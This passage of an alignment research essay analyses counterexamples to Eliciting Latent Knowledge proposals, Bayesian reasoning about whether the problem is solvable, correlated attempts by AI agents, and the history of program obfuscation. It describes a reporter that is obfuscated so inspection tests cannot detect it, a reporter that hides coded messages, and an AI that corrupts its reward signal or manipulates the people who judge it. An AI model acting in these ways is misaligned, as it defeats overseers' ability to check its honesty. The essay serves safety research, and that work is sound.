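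To test the candidate premise, suppose that translation is always cheaper than simulation:

| Proposal | Bad reporter | What the counterexample relies on | Still works if translation is cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | Plain human simulator | Translation is more complex than simulation | No |
| Search the reporter for a model of human reasoning | Scrambled human simulator | Simulation is much cheaper, even after scrambling | No |
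| Hide random parts of the input | Simulator that allows for the missing parts | Simulation is much cheaper | No |
| Penalise use of the late stages of prediction | Reporter that stops when it knows what humans will believe | The predictor can settle this before it settles the truth | Yes |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | Reporter that hides messages | The answers leave room for a code | Yes |
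| Penalise abrupt changes in answers | Human simulator | A small change in the predictor's state can be a large change in the world | Yes |
| Train in simulations labelled with the truth | Reporter that is honest only in simulation | Realistic simulations are too hard to build | Yes |

So the counterexamples don't all rest on this premise, and many of the later ones don't involve it. The premise is still more important than the table suggests. If translating were always simpler than simulating a human, the plain complexity penalty would favour the translator. The builder would then hardly need the more elaborate proposals, and objections to them would matter much less.

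### The obfuscated human simulator

The scrambled simulator in the table could undermine any test that inspects the reporter's workings as well as its answers.

These tests look for the description of human reasoning that a human simulator must contain. Developers might train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activations, or measure how much they have to alter the reporter before it predicts human behaviour well. The behaviour being predicted, such as what people say when they are unsure, has to be something other than the reporter's ordinary answers. If a reporter is easy to convert into a predictor of human behaviour, it is probably a human simulator, and training can penalise it.

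The breaker replies with an obfuscated human simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are very hard to understand or reuse. ARC mentions an extreme form from cryptography, indistinguishability obfuscation, which researchers widely consider possible. If the reporter were obfuscated this way, developers could do essentially nothing with it except ask it questions. Much simpler obfuscation would defeat the tests that entrants proposed.

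Obfuscation makes the simulator more complicated, but if the shared premise holds and simulation is much simpler than translation, the obfuscated simulator is still simpler than a direct translator. It also doesn't help the developers predict human behaviour, since unscrambling it may be harder than learning to predict humans from scratch. The test therefore gives the same result for an obfuscated simulator as for a direct translator.

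The same trick defeats a variant of the test for reporters that work with many predictors. This variant also penalises any reporter that developers could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. The breaker scrambles the simulator together with its check on the predictor, so nobody can easily remove the check.

A builder could still object that this argument compares only how well the finished reporters score. It doesn't show that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, would ever arrive at an obfuscated program. Under the worst-case standard, the builder has to show that it wouldn't, which nobody has done. Whether it would in practice is a separate question for someone estimating the risk.

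### Writing the procedure for ELK

The counterexamples to better data and those to extra penalties can be combined into one procedure:

1. Find out who or what labels the training data, and let the reporter simulate it.
2. For each further test the builder adds, modify the simulator so that it passes.
3. Choose a predictor so large that the modified simulator is still cheaper than honest translation.

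Demski gives the general form of the first step. The feedback we use to teach an AI may fit the lesson we intend, but it also fits a precise model of the process that produces the feedback. The human simulator is one instance, and an AI that tries to seize control of its reward signal is another.

Demski also applies the idea to a proposal from outside ELK. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns from rewards and gets feedback only about the situation it is in, so it never sees anything that contradicts the hypothesis that the goal is whatever number the reward circuit puts out. Everitt and colleagues proposed letting the AI learn from feedback about other situations too. Humans could then describe a hypothetical case in which the AI corrupts its reward signal and give that case a low score, which rules out the simple hypothesis. But an AI that models the feedback process in more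 detail might try to manipulate the people who judge the hypothetical case, so the first step works again after a small change.

This step shows only that the feedback can't settle the matter, and something else might. The commenter who thought the game was skewed gives the example of an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds. If it starts training with a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, the first updates may attach to the diamond concept, and the AI may never develop an interest in the training process. The commenter would rather ask which training conditions lead an AI to model the feedback process precisely.

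For ELK, the rest of the procedure is meant to deal with that kind of reply, at least where the developers use penalties to favour honesty. Let *s* be the cost of simulating the labeller, *w* the extra cost of passing the builder's tests, and *t* the cost of honest translation. The bad reporter wins if

*s* + *w* < *t*.

With *s* = 100 and *w* = 30, a small predictor with *t* = 90 gives an honest reporter, and a large one with *t* = 500 doesn't. If *s* and *w* stay fixed while *t* grows without limit, the predictor eventually becomes large enough that the reporter isn't honest. When the predictor is small, the procedure correctly doesn't count the complexity penalty as broken.

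The argument is weakest at *w*, because for each new test the breaker has to think of a modification and argue that it keeps *w* small. Random answers, obfuscation and the check on the predictor are all plausible, but nothing guarantees that such a modification exists for every test. A consistency test might make *w* grow as fast as *t*.

The contest was a reasonable test of the procedure because ARC had described the human simulator before anyone entered. The simulator is a counterexample to the proposal to hide random parts of the input. Hiding them was meant to make the simulator's job harder, because it could no longer be sure what clues the human had seen. The breaker modifies the simulator to give the best answer under that uncertainty, and it still needs little computation.

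But the procedure doesn't work on the proposal to penalise abrupt changes. Even if the simulator takes very little computation, it might be less smooth than an honest reporter, so ARC had to add a claim about how the predictor stores information. The procedure also doesn't work on training in simulated worlds, where the labels are true by construction and a reporter that reproduces them is therefore honest, at least inside the simulation. ARC objected that sufficiently realistic simulations are prohibitively hard to build, and that a reporter honest in simulation may not stay honest in the real world.

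Christiano and colleagues didn't claim to have a general counterexample either. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that scores the translator above the simulator. By the end of their report, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty "rather than a slew of technical difficulties". They thought that if there was a fundamental difficulty, nobody had found a counterexample that cleanly captured it, and that finding such a counterexample would be major progress.

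In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later considered a deeper possible cause. Perhaps a model can predict the same footage through two different mechanisms, a safe diamond and a hacked camera, that no efficient method can tell apart. This would be a problem for many approaches, however hard simulating is relative to translating. But ARC discussed four possible ways to deal with sensor tampering even if such mechanisms exist.

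### A recipe that breaks definitions of knowledge

Philosophers have a more complete procedure of this kind. Knowledge was traditionally defined as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Other philosophers repaired the definition by adding conditions, and new counterexamples followed for decades. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that this would never end, and gave a recipe for the next counterexample:

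1. Take a belief that is justified strongly enough for knowledge but is false through bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true and has nothing to do with the justification.
3. The belief is now both justified and true, but the person doesn't know it, because it is true only by luck.

Her example is Mary, who sees a man in dim light, sitting in her husband's usual chair. Mary has good eyesight and has recognised her husband from this distance many times. This time the man is his brother, whom she has every reason to think is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is justified but false. Suppose the husband is also in the room, on the other side, where she can't see him. Her belief is then true and her reasons haven't changed, but we wouldn't say she knows he is there.

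The recipe applies to every definition of knowledge as true belief plus a further condition that is closely linked to truth but doesn't guarantee it. It is therefore always possible for a false belief to meet the condition, which gives the recipe its starting point. The error must be due to bad luck, because if some describable feature explained all the errors, the definition could exclude that feature and would then guarantee truth. Nothing comparable in the ELK procedure ensures that an easy modification exists.

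Zagzebski also applied the recipe to repairs meant to avoid the problem. Mary's case was a reply to Alvin Plantinga, who held that knowledge requires the believer's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary's faculties are working as well as they normally do when she judges correctly.

Other philosophers had required that no further evidence would undermine the belief. Zagzebski answers them with the example of a doctor whose patient has all the symptoms of virus X and very high antibodies against it. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. The doctor's belief that the patient has X is well supported, and she can find no significant evidence against it, but it is false. Zagzebski then changes the case so that the patient has just caught X, too recently for it to affect the symptoms or the blood test,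 which makes the diagnosis correct by luck.

A definition of knowledge can avoid the recipe for counterexamples. The condition it adds to true belief might guarantee truth, though few philosophers want to say that nobody can be justified in believing something false. That condition might instead have so little to do with truth that lucky cases count as knowledge. Zagzebski also allows for adding a clause about luck to the definition.

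*Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit, 2003) gives a more direct reply. It uses "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge, and proposes that a belief is warranted only if it wouldn't be accidentally true if it were true. For example, visitors to a zoo see a mule that the zookeeper painted to look like a zebra after accidentally poisoning the only real one. The visitors' belief that there is a zebra in the enclosure is false. If there were a zebra there, it would most likely be because the original had survived or the zookeeper had found another, and the visitors would be seeing it in the normal way. Their belief wouldn't then be accidentally true, so it can meet the condition even though it is false.

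The next step in the recipe is to hide a live zebra somewhere in the enclosure. The belief becomes true, but only by accident, so it no longer meets the condition. The recipe works only if the good luck leaves the warrant unchanged, and here it doesn't. I think this is a real gap in Zagzebski's argument, since a condition can block these cases without guaranteeing truth. But the gap is narrow, because the condition is close to the clause about luck that she had already allowed for, and it depends on an unexplained idea of when a belief is "properly related" to the facts that make it true.

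### Arguing from the record alone

Timothy Williamson reaches a similar conclusion to Zagzebski's with a much simpler argument. In *Knowledge First* (2014), he argued that the search for a definition of knowledge was a "degenerating research program". The definitions grew more contrived and were refuted by counterexamples one after another, and there had never been a good reason to expect a definition. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he added that the successive attempts didn't seem to be getting any closer to a correct one.

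Cassam (2009), in *What is Knowledge?*, gave two replies to an earlier version of this argument. The first was that fifty years isn't long in philosophy. The second was that someone has to show that every existing definition fails, which Williamson had merely assumed. Nobody could be expected to check every definition, so we might look for a shared feature that would justify rejecting them all together. Cassam pointed out that if we found one, we would no longer need the argument from the record.

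I think Cassam is right about that, but the record of failed attempts is still some evidence in the meantime. Williamson points out that the attempts weren't getting closer, which is better evidence than their number, because a series of near misses would suggest that a successful definition was possible. Still, we can't use this argument to work out which definitions are hopeless. Zagzebski's recipe, by contrast, applies to a stated class of definitions, and a critic can point to the step that fails.

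Williamson also offered an argument based on a shared feature. He argued that knowing is a purely mental concept and truth isn't mental, so no concept that has truth as a component can be the concept of knowing. Cassam tests this kind of argument on a definition that works, "a bachelor is an unmarried man". "Bachelor" is a concept of marital status and "man" isn't, so by the same reasoning "bachelor" can't mean "unmarried man", which it does. The reply is that "bachelor" isn't purely about marital status, but Cassam doubts that anyone has shown "knows" to be purely mental.

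*Williamson on Defining Knowledge* (2020) likewise rejects this support for Williamson's conclusion and finds no suitable evidence for it apart from the record of failed definitions. Cassam's test is worth applying to any general procedure for producing counterexamples. If the procedure also "breaks" something known to succeed, the procedure is at fault.

### Whether the pattern comes from the breaker

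A shared pattern may also come from the people who described the failures. ARC supplied most of the ELK counterexamples, in its report and in its replies to contest entries. A breaker who has found one type of counterexample that works will naturally try it first on every new proposal, and can stop as soon as it succeeds. The log then lists the same cause many times, even if several proposals would also have failed for other reasons.

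The prize results are especially prone to this because ARC grouped the entries by counterexample, so proposals within a group share a cause of failure by construction. The contest rules had a similar effect. They required entrants to assume that translating the predictor's concepts could be arbitrarily complicated, which is nearly the premise that translation is more demanding than simulation, so it is unsurprising that this premise appears so often in the replies.

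The ELK report narrowed the scope further by concentrating on "ontology identification", the problem of matching the predictor's concepts to ours when the predictor is a simple probabilistic model. Christiano and colleagues left for later most of the difficulty posed by predictors that contain learned processes with goals of their own. They described the two as "genres of counterexamples" rather than cleanly separate problems, and they were very unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If it is nearer 5%, a premise shared by every counterexample in the report could still explain only a small part of why ELK is hard.

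They also tried several other simple models of how a predictor might work and found similar counterexamples in all of them. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one toy model, but the same people searched for counterexamples in each model.

A better check would be to give the proposals to a new breaker, without the existing counterexamples, and see whether the new counterexamples rely on the same premises. The original breaker could also look for a second counterexample to each proposal that doesn't use the shared premise. If there usually is one, finding a way around the premise won't save many proposals. Someone else should also re-sort the log by what the builder was trying to do, since a cause that still appears in most of the groups can't be a result of how ARC sorted them.

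## Calculating what a run of failures shows

Nobody has found a general counterexample to ELK, so for now anyone who thinks it unsolvable has to argue from the failures themselves. Bayes' theorem shows how much those failures are worth, given three inputs:

- *p*, the chance that the problem is solvable, as judged before the attempts
- *h*, the chance that one attempt succeeds if the problem is solvable
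- *k*, the effective number of attempts, meaning how many independent attempts the actual ones are worth as evidence

If the problem is unsolvable, every attempt fails. If it is solvable, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *h*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Since nobody knows *h*, we average this over the values it might have, weighting each by how likely it seems, and write the average as E[(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>]. After *k* failures, the chance that the problem is solvable is

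*p* E[(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / (*p* E[(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>] + 1 − *p*).

For example, if *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01, then 500 of 1,000 problems like this one are solvable. After 197 attempts, the number of entries to the ELK contest, about 69 of those (14%) would still be unsolved, along with all 500 unsolvable ones. So about 12% of the 569 unsolved problems would be solvable.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for ELK. The figures below all start from *p* = 0.5 and only illustrate how the answer depends on the inputs.

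| Effective attempts | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all fail, if solvable | Chance of solvability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| 197 | 0.1% | 82% | 45% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% | 48% |
| 197 | Unknown, all values equally likely | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 197 | Unknown, spread evenly on a log scale from one in a million to 1 | 58% | 37% |

So the same contest could leave the even odds almost untouched or nearly settle the question.

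### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Failures are informative only if we would expect a solvable problem to have produced a success by now. If *h* is 1%, 197 attempts at a solvable problem should produce about two successes, so seeing none is somewhat surprising. If *h* is 0.1%, we would expect none even if the problem were solvable.

The last two rows both describe someone who doesn't know *h*, but they spread the uncertainty differently. A run of 197 failures can't rule out values of *h* below 1 in 197. If all values are equally likely, those small values get only about 0.5% of the weight. On the log scale they get about 62%, because the range from one in a million to one in 100,000 gets as much weight as the range from 10% to 100%.

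The same mathematics appears in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examines language models that get many tries at each of 128 maths problems, and attackers who make many attempts to get past a model's safeguards. On any one problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over all the problems, it usually falls much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved after very many tries. The paper proves that the long-run rate depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. In one exception, every harmful prompt got past the model's safeguards within the allowed number of attempts, and the average fell faster.

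ELK is a single problem, and the spread here is in our beliefs about *h*, but the calculation is the same. The result depends mainly on how much weight someone gives to success rates too small to detect in 197 attempts. We can't determine that weight from the contest. The chance of solvability falls to 15% if the log scale starts at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, and it is 44% if the scale starts at one in a trillion.

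We can at least reject the fourth row, which treats all values of *h* as equally likely. This implies that the first proposal for a solvable problem has a 50% chance of working. Davidson objected to this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates how soon AI will match people at virtually all cognitive tasks and counts each year of research as a failed trial. A comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines* adds that, under this assumption, the predictions for the early years depend on whether a trial is a day, a year or thirty years. The result for the contest also depends on what we count as a trial. The chance of solvability is 0.5% if we count all 197 entries, 5% if we count the seventeen strategies in ARC's write-up, and 33% if we count the whole contest as one attempt.

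Davidson instead chooses the chance of success on the first trial directly. If that chance is 1/*X*, a simple version of the method puts the chance that *k* attempts at a solvable problem all fail at

(*X* − 1) / (*X* − 1 + *k*).

Setting *X* = 2 gives the fourth row of the table again. For a year of AI research, Davidson favoured values of *X* from 100 to 1,000, with 300 in the middle. If we use these values for a contest entry, 197 failures reduce the even odds to between 25% and 46%, with 38% in the middle. A contest entry differs from a year of research, but a first-trial chance of 1 in 300 is much easier to defend for a hard problem than 1 in 2.

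### Hard or unsolvable

Failures are also evidence of how hard a problem is. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a problem is unsolvable, a 25% chance that it is solvable with *h* = 5%, and a 25% chance that it is solvable with *h* = 0.05%. After 197 failures, we can practically rule out *h* = 5%. The chance that the problem is unsolvable rises to 69%, and the chance that it is solvable but hard rises to 31%. Another 197 failures raise the chance that it is unsolvable only to 71%, because they are likely under both remaining hypotheses.

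Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, found the same limitation in an argument from physics. Physicists sometimes trust an untested theory because years of searching haven't turned up an alternative. Dawid and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the failed search supports the theory unless we are certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. But it also supports the idea that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support that more strongly. How strongly it supports each depends on judgements that differ between scientists.

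### How many attempts the contest was worth

The formula treats the attempts as independent, but the contest entries converged more than the Alignment Research Center had expected.

A standard correction comes from survey statistics. If *n* attempts have an average correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, their effective number is

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.12, 197 attempts are worth about 8 independent ones. Adding more can't raise that number above 1/*ρ*, or about 8.3, so another thousand similar attempts would hardly matter.

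This version assumes that every entry is equally similar to every other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the correction to families of test prompts written from a common template, where only prompts within the same family are correlated. If the contest entries also came in families of about twelve, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family and none between families, the 197 entries would count as about 30. With *h* = 1%, the chance that the problem is solvable would then be 43%, compared with 48% if they counted as 8.

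Another problem with the correction is that it measures the precision of an average of correlated observations, when we need the chance that they all fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model, in which all the attempts share one success rate, drawn at random from a range. With an average success rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.12, this model gives a 78% chance that 197 attempts at a solvable problem all fail. That is about the chance that 25 independent attempts would all fail, so the correction's figure of 8 is too low. The chance that the problem is solvable is then 44%.

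In this model, the correlation between failures comes only from our uncertainty about *h*. If I don't know whether *h* is large or tiny, each failure makes me expect the next, even if the entrants never spoke to each other. Someone who has already averaged over *h* has accounted for this correlation, so they shouldn't also reduce 197 to 8 because of it. They should reduce the count only for entries that repeat an idea, since a second copy of a broken proposal would fail whatever *h* is. Counting seventeen ideas instead of 197 entries changes the last row of the table only a little, raising the chance of solvability from 37% to 43%.

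### Attempts by copies of one AI model

AI agents can now produce far more attempts than a contest can, but those attempts may be much more alike. Some of the evidence comes from tasks where models judge or estimate things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine leading models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences are logically related, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about two independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

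Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), unlimited ratings from one model would be worth between 1.04 and 3.13 independent ones, depending on the model and the task. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in two rough estimates of an unknown quantity had a correlation of 0.91 when both estimates came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Using different models therefore helps, but it raises the value of unlimited estimates only from about 1.1 independent ones to about 1.7.

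These figures are for questions with known answers, so we can't assume they apply to research proposals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides some direct evidence about research. Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. When researchers gave each copy a different starting point, even a vague one, the copies nearly reached the maximum score. Without different starting points, they all soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

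*Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that were training models. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same main dataset from a pool of 447, and none ran a controlled comparison with another. One agent later noticed that the whole team was relying on the same dataset, but the team's attempts to diversify failed. The agents could read one another's files, so copying may explain part of the agreement.

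Copying is less likely to explain what the organisation Arcadia Impact found when it repeated entire runs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a case in which agents had to collect evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. The agents in two separate runs, which used different Claude models, decided without anyone suggesting it to calculate how much of a popular evaluation tool Claude had written, and made this their main evidence.

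*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracks the variety of methods that automated researchers proposed for ten kinds of alignment failure. For most of the failures, the researchers settled on one type of method partway through, but for three, including reward hacking, they kept exploring until the end.

If 10,000 runs on ELK had a correlation of 0.5, the survey formula would count them as two independent attempts. As with the contest, that may be too low, but the number of runs is clearly a poor guide to *k*. It would be better to count the distinct ideas and record which models and starting points produced them.

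A more capable model also changes *h*. If a solver has a 6% chance of solving a problem, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's model solves major open problems, its failure is about as much evidence as six failures by solvers with a 1% chance. A new model's first serious failure could therefore be stronger evidence than the old model's thousandth.

### A breaker who rejects sound proposals

So far, *h* has been the chance that a proposal is sound. But we observe only whether it survives the breaker, who may reject a sound proposal by mistake. If this happens with probability *r*, we should replace *h* with *h*(1 − *r*). With *h* = 1% and 197 independent failed attempts, the chance that the problem is solvable is 12% if the breaker never rejects a sound proposal, 27% if the breaker rejects half of them, and 45% if the breaker rejects nine in ten.

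Whether rejecting a method is a mistake depends on the question. Under the worst-case standard, a far-fetched counterexample justifies rejecting a method. If the question is only whether a workable method exists, the same rejection may be a mistake, and *r* could be very high.

The breaker's mistakes may not be independent either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies a program that marks eight answers by a language model to each maths problem. The program's errors on the eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight checks were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero when the answers differed only in formatting, such as the notation for a degree sign. It was high when the program had to interpret a fraction or a square root, because if it misread one answer it tended to misread the others.

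For ELK, the equivalent would be a false assumption behind many of the counterexamples. For instance, simulating a human might not take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge. If there is a 10% chance that such a mistake would have led the breaker to reject every sound proposal, then with *h* = 1%, the chance that all 197 entries fail even though ELK is solvable rises from 14% to 22%, and the chance of solvability rises from 12% to 18%. Only checking the assumption can bring the chance of solvability below 9%. More failures can't, because a breaker making this mistake would reject further proposals even if they were sound.

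### Failed attempts to prove impossibility

People have also tried and failed to show that problems are unsolvable, and those failures are some evidence that the problems are solvable. Eva and Hartmann (2017) show in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that not having found a good argument for a claim can be evidence against it. The same reasoning applies to the claim's negation, so someone who counts only the missing arguments on one side is usually ignoring relevant evidence.

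Suppose people have made *m* independent attempts to prove a problem unsolvable, each with a chance *g* of succeeding if it really is. The odds of solvability are then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × E[(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / E[(1 − *g*)<sup>*m*</sup>].

Suppose the problem starts with a 50% chance of being solvable, and each proposal has a 1% chance of working if it is (*h* = 1%). After 197 failed proposals, the chance of solvability falls to 12%. Twenty failed attempts to prove the problem unsolvable would raise it to 28%, if each attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding on an unsolvable problem (*g* = 5%).

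For ELK, this correction is probably small. There was no contest for impossibility proofs, and without an exact formulation of the problem, an attempted proof had almost no chance of succeeding, so a failed attempt is almost no evidence either way. Anyone who thinks the 2026 impossibility theorem covers the problem ARC meant doesn't need the calculation.

### Where to start

The figures above all assume even odds at the start. With *h* = 1%, 197 independent failures reduce a starting probability of 90% to 55%, and a starting probability of 10% to 1.5%. The debate over the right starting probability is mostly about alignment or control as a whole, so anyone applying it to ELK must also judge how well it carries over.

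In *My research methodology*, written in 2021 before the contest, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of serious failure at 25–50%, and referred to a "50% probability of possibility". His reasons included that theory problems tend to get resolved, that the project had looked much harder to him ten years earlier, and that he had yet to see a good reason why alignment should be impossible. Many successful machine-learning methods are simple algorithms that looked good on paper, and he hoped alignment methods could be too. He called these reasons "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and thought it would be crazy to be confident on that basis.

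Taken literally, the two figures imply that he had at least a 50% chance of finding a strategy if one exists. If his whole effort failed, he should then put the chance that one exists at 33% or less. He may not have meant the figures so exactly, since the 50% could be the top of his range. They also already take some failures into account, because he had by then found problems with several of his own algorithms. In the comments, he based his hope about how AI would turn out less on finding such a strategy than on the chance that improvised methods would work until early AI systems had "completely changed the game".

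Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, is far more pessimistic about the outcome, but he doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him saying that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. In 2022 he again denied that alignment was impossible in principle, and suggested that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He worried that researchers today have no such textbook, little time, and only one chance to get it right. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical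 understanding or methods".

In the formula, this is a high *p* and a very low *h*. Yudkowsky hasn't given figures for either, but if *p* were 95% and *h* were one in 10,000, the chance that the problem is solvable would still be 94.9% after 197 failures. He would expect a long run of broken proposals even if the problem were solvable, so the run gives him hardly any reason to think it unsolvable.

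The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects to presuming that the control problem is solvable. In 2024, SciTechDaily quoted him as saying that there is no evidence or proof that it can be solved, and that researchers should show that it can be before they try to build controlled AI. Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* calls this standard practice in computer science, where people first check that a problem isn't in an unsolvable class. An opinion piece in The Hill puts the burden of proof on those who say the problem is solvable.

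This exaggerates what computer scientists do. They do check whether a new problem resembles a known unsolvable one, but the usual way to show that a problem is solvable is to solve it. The demand makes more sense as a rule about what to build. Someone could accept that rule while thinking that the problem is probably solvable, so it doesn't supply a value for *p*. The missing proof of solvability does lower *p* somewhat, but by Eva and Hartmann's reasoning we also have to count any missing proof of impossibility. To justify a low figure, sceptics need positive arguments for impossibility. Some offer them, including the piece in The Hill, which argues that we can have only limited confidence in any check of an intelligent agent's behaviour.

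Davidson gave a 10–20% starting weight to the possibility that human-level AI was impossible, and described the choice as intuitive. The same weight here would mean a *p* of 80–90%. Famous successes could make *p* look too high, because we mostly remember the engineering problems that people solved. A sceptic could also argue that most combinations of requirements anyone might write down are unattainable, but researchers don't choose problems at random from those combinations.

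Yampolskiy's position has since hardened, or at least become more explicit. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that a pause in development wouldn't be enough and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He argued that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes and even if someone hacks it. This is a much stricter requirement than getting an honest answer about a diamond. Someone could assign a *p* close to zero to meeting it and still think that ELK has even odds of being solvable.

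## How earlier runs of failure ended

The calculation depends on success rates that nobody has measured for ELK. Researchers in other fields have also failed for years at problems, some of which turned out to have solutions and some of which did not. We can check whether anything in the record before the answers were known would have distinguished the two groups.

### Program obfuscation

Program obfuscation, which ELK's breaker used to hide a human simulator, would also let a company sell software without revealing how it works. Cryptographers have considered the idea since at least 1976, according to *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022), but for 25 years they mostly discussed it without an exact definition.

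In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined an obfuscated program as a "virtual black box", meaning that anything someone could efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by running it on inputs of their choice. They proved that no general-purpose obfuscator can meet this definition.

The proof constructs programs that no obfuscator can protect. Choose two long secret strings, *a* and *b*, at random, and write two programs:

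- Program C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and outputs 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the obfuscated code of C can give it to D, which outputs 1. This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, because it still has to run. Someone who can only run the two programs has no code to give D and would have to guess *a* to see C output anything but 0, so they can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs doesn't. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program. They also handled programs that accept only inputs of a fixed size, which may be too small to hold the program's own code.

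The argument doesn't depend on how the obfuscator works, so it covers obfuscators that nobody has invented yet. It also gives the stronger kind of impossibility result, in which the same family of programs defeats every method. An obfuscator might still protect many other programs.

The same paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If someone obfuscates one of two programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one it was. For example, one program might compute (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² and the other 4*xy*, padded to the same length. The obfuscated version must not reveal which formula the programmer used. The proof about black boxes doesn't rule out iO. Any program that does the job of C and D gives away the same secret, so the secret doesn't show which program was obfuscated.

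Nobody could easily have proved iO impossible either. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently convert every program to a standard form that hides the original, and iO would exist. An unconditional proof that iO is impossible would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers wouldn't have expected such a proof even if iO were impossible, so the lack of one was hardly evidence that iO was possible.

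### From broken candidates to a construction

The first candidate for iO appeared in 2013, twelve years after iO was defined. It relied on multilinear maps, a new tool for calculating with hidden numbers. Many more candidates followed. Most had no security proof from a simple assumption, and others relied on an assumption invented for the purpose. Cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions, and Jain and colleagues describe cycles of attacks and fixes that further reduced their confidence.

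But later constructions didn't need the high-degree multilinear maps that the early ones used. The degree limits how complicated the hidden calculation can be. Researchers first found that degree 3 would be enough, which didn't help immediately because the known degree-3 maps had the same weaknesses as the others. Degree 2 would be much better, since cryptographers had used degree-2 maps, called bilinear maps, for years. Researchers got down to degree 2 by adding new kinds of pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Attackers broke some of these generators too, and Jain and colleagues report that studying the limits of the attacks helped them design replacements.

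By 2020, only one component still lacked a well-studied basis. Jain, Lin and Sahai built it in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), using an assumption called learning parity with noise. Suppose we publish many random linear equations in some hidden numbers, but replace a small share of the answers with random values. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell the published answers from purely random ones. The problem comes from 1950s research on error-correcting codes, and people had made very little progress on it since. The full construction used three other assumptions, and a later version dropped one of them.

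Anyone who could efficiently break this obfuscator could also break at least one of the assumptions. We can't prove those assumptions, so the repeated failures at obfuscation ended in a solution that people trust largely because decades of attacks on its assumptions have also failed.

The record in practical obfuscation looked much worse. In 2021, the year after the construction, a contest tested improvised methods for hiding code, and attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended. The contest was for methods that people could actually use, so its results didn't show that obfuscation was impossible in general. The 2020 construction is very complex, and in 2022 Jain and colleagues still listed an efficient version as an open problem. Virtual black-box obfuscation was therefore impossible, iO was possible if the assumptions hold, and whether practical iO was possible remained unknown.

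### Whether the attacks of 2026 reach the construction

If someone broke one of the assumptions, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would again lack a secure construction, but that wouldn't prove it impossible. Three results from 2026 come close enough to the assumptions to need checking.

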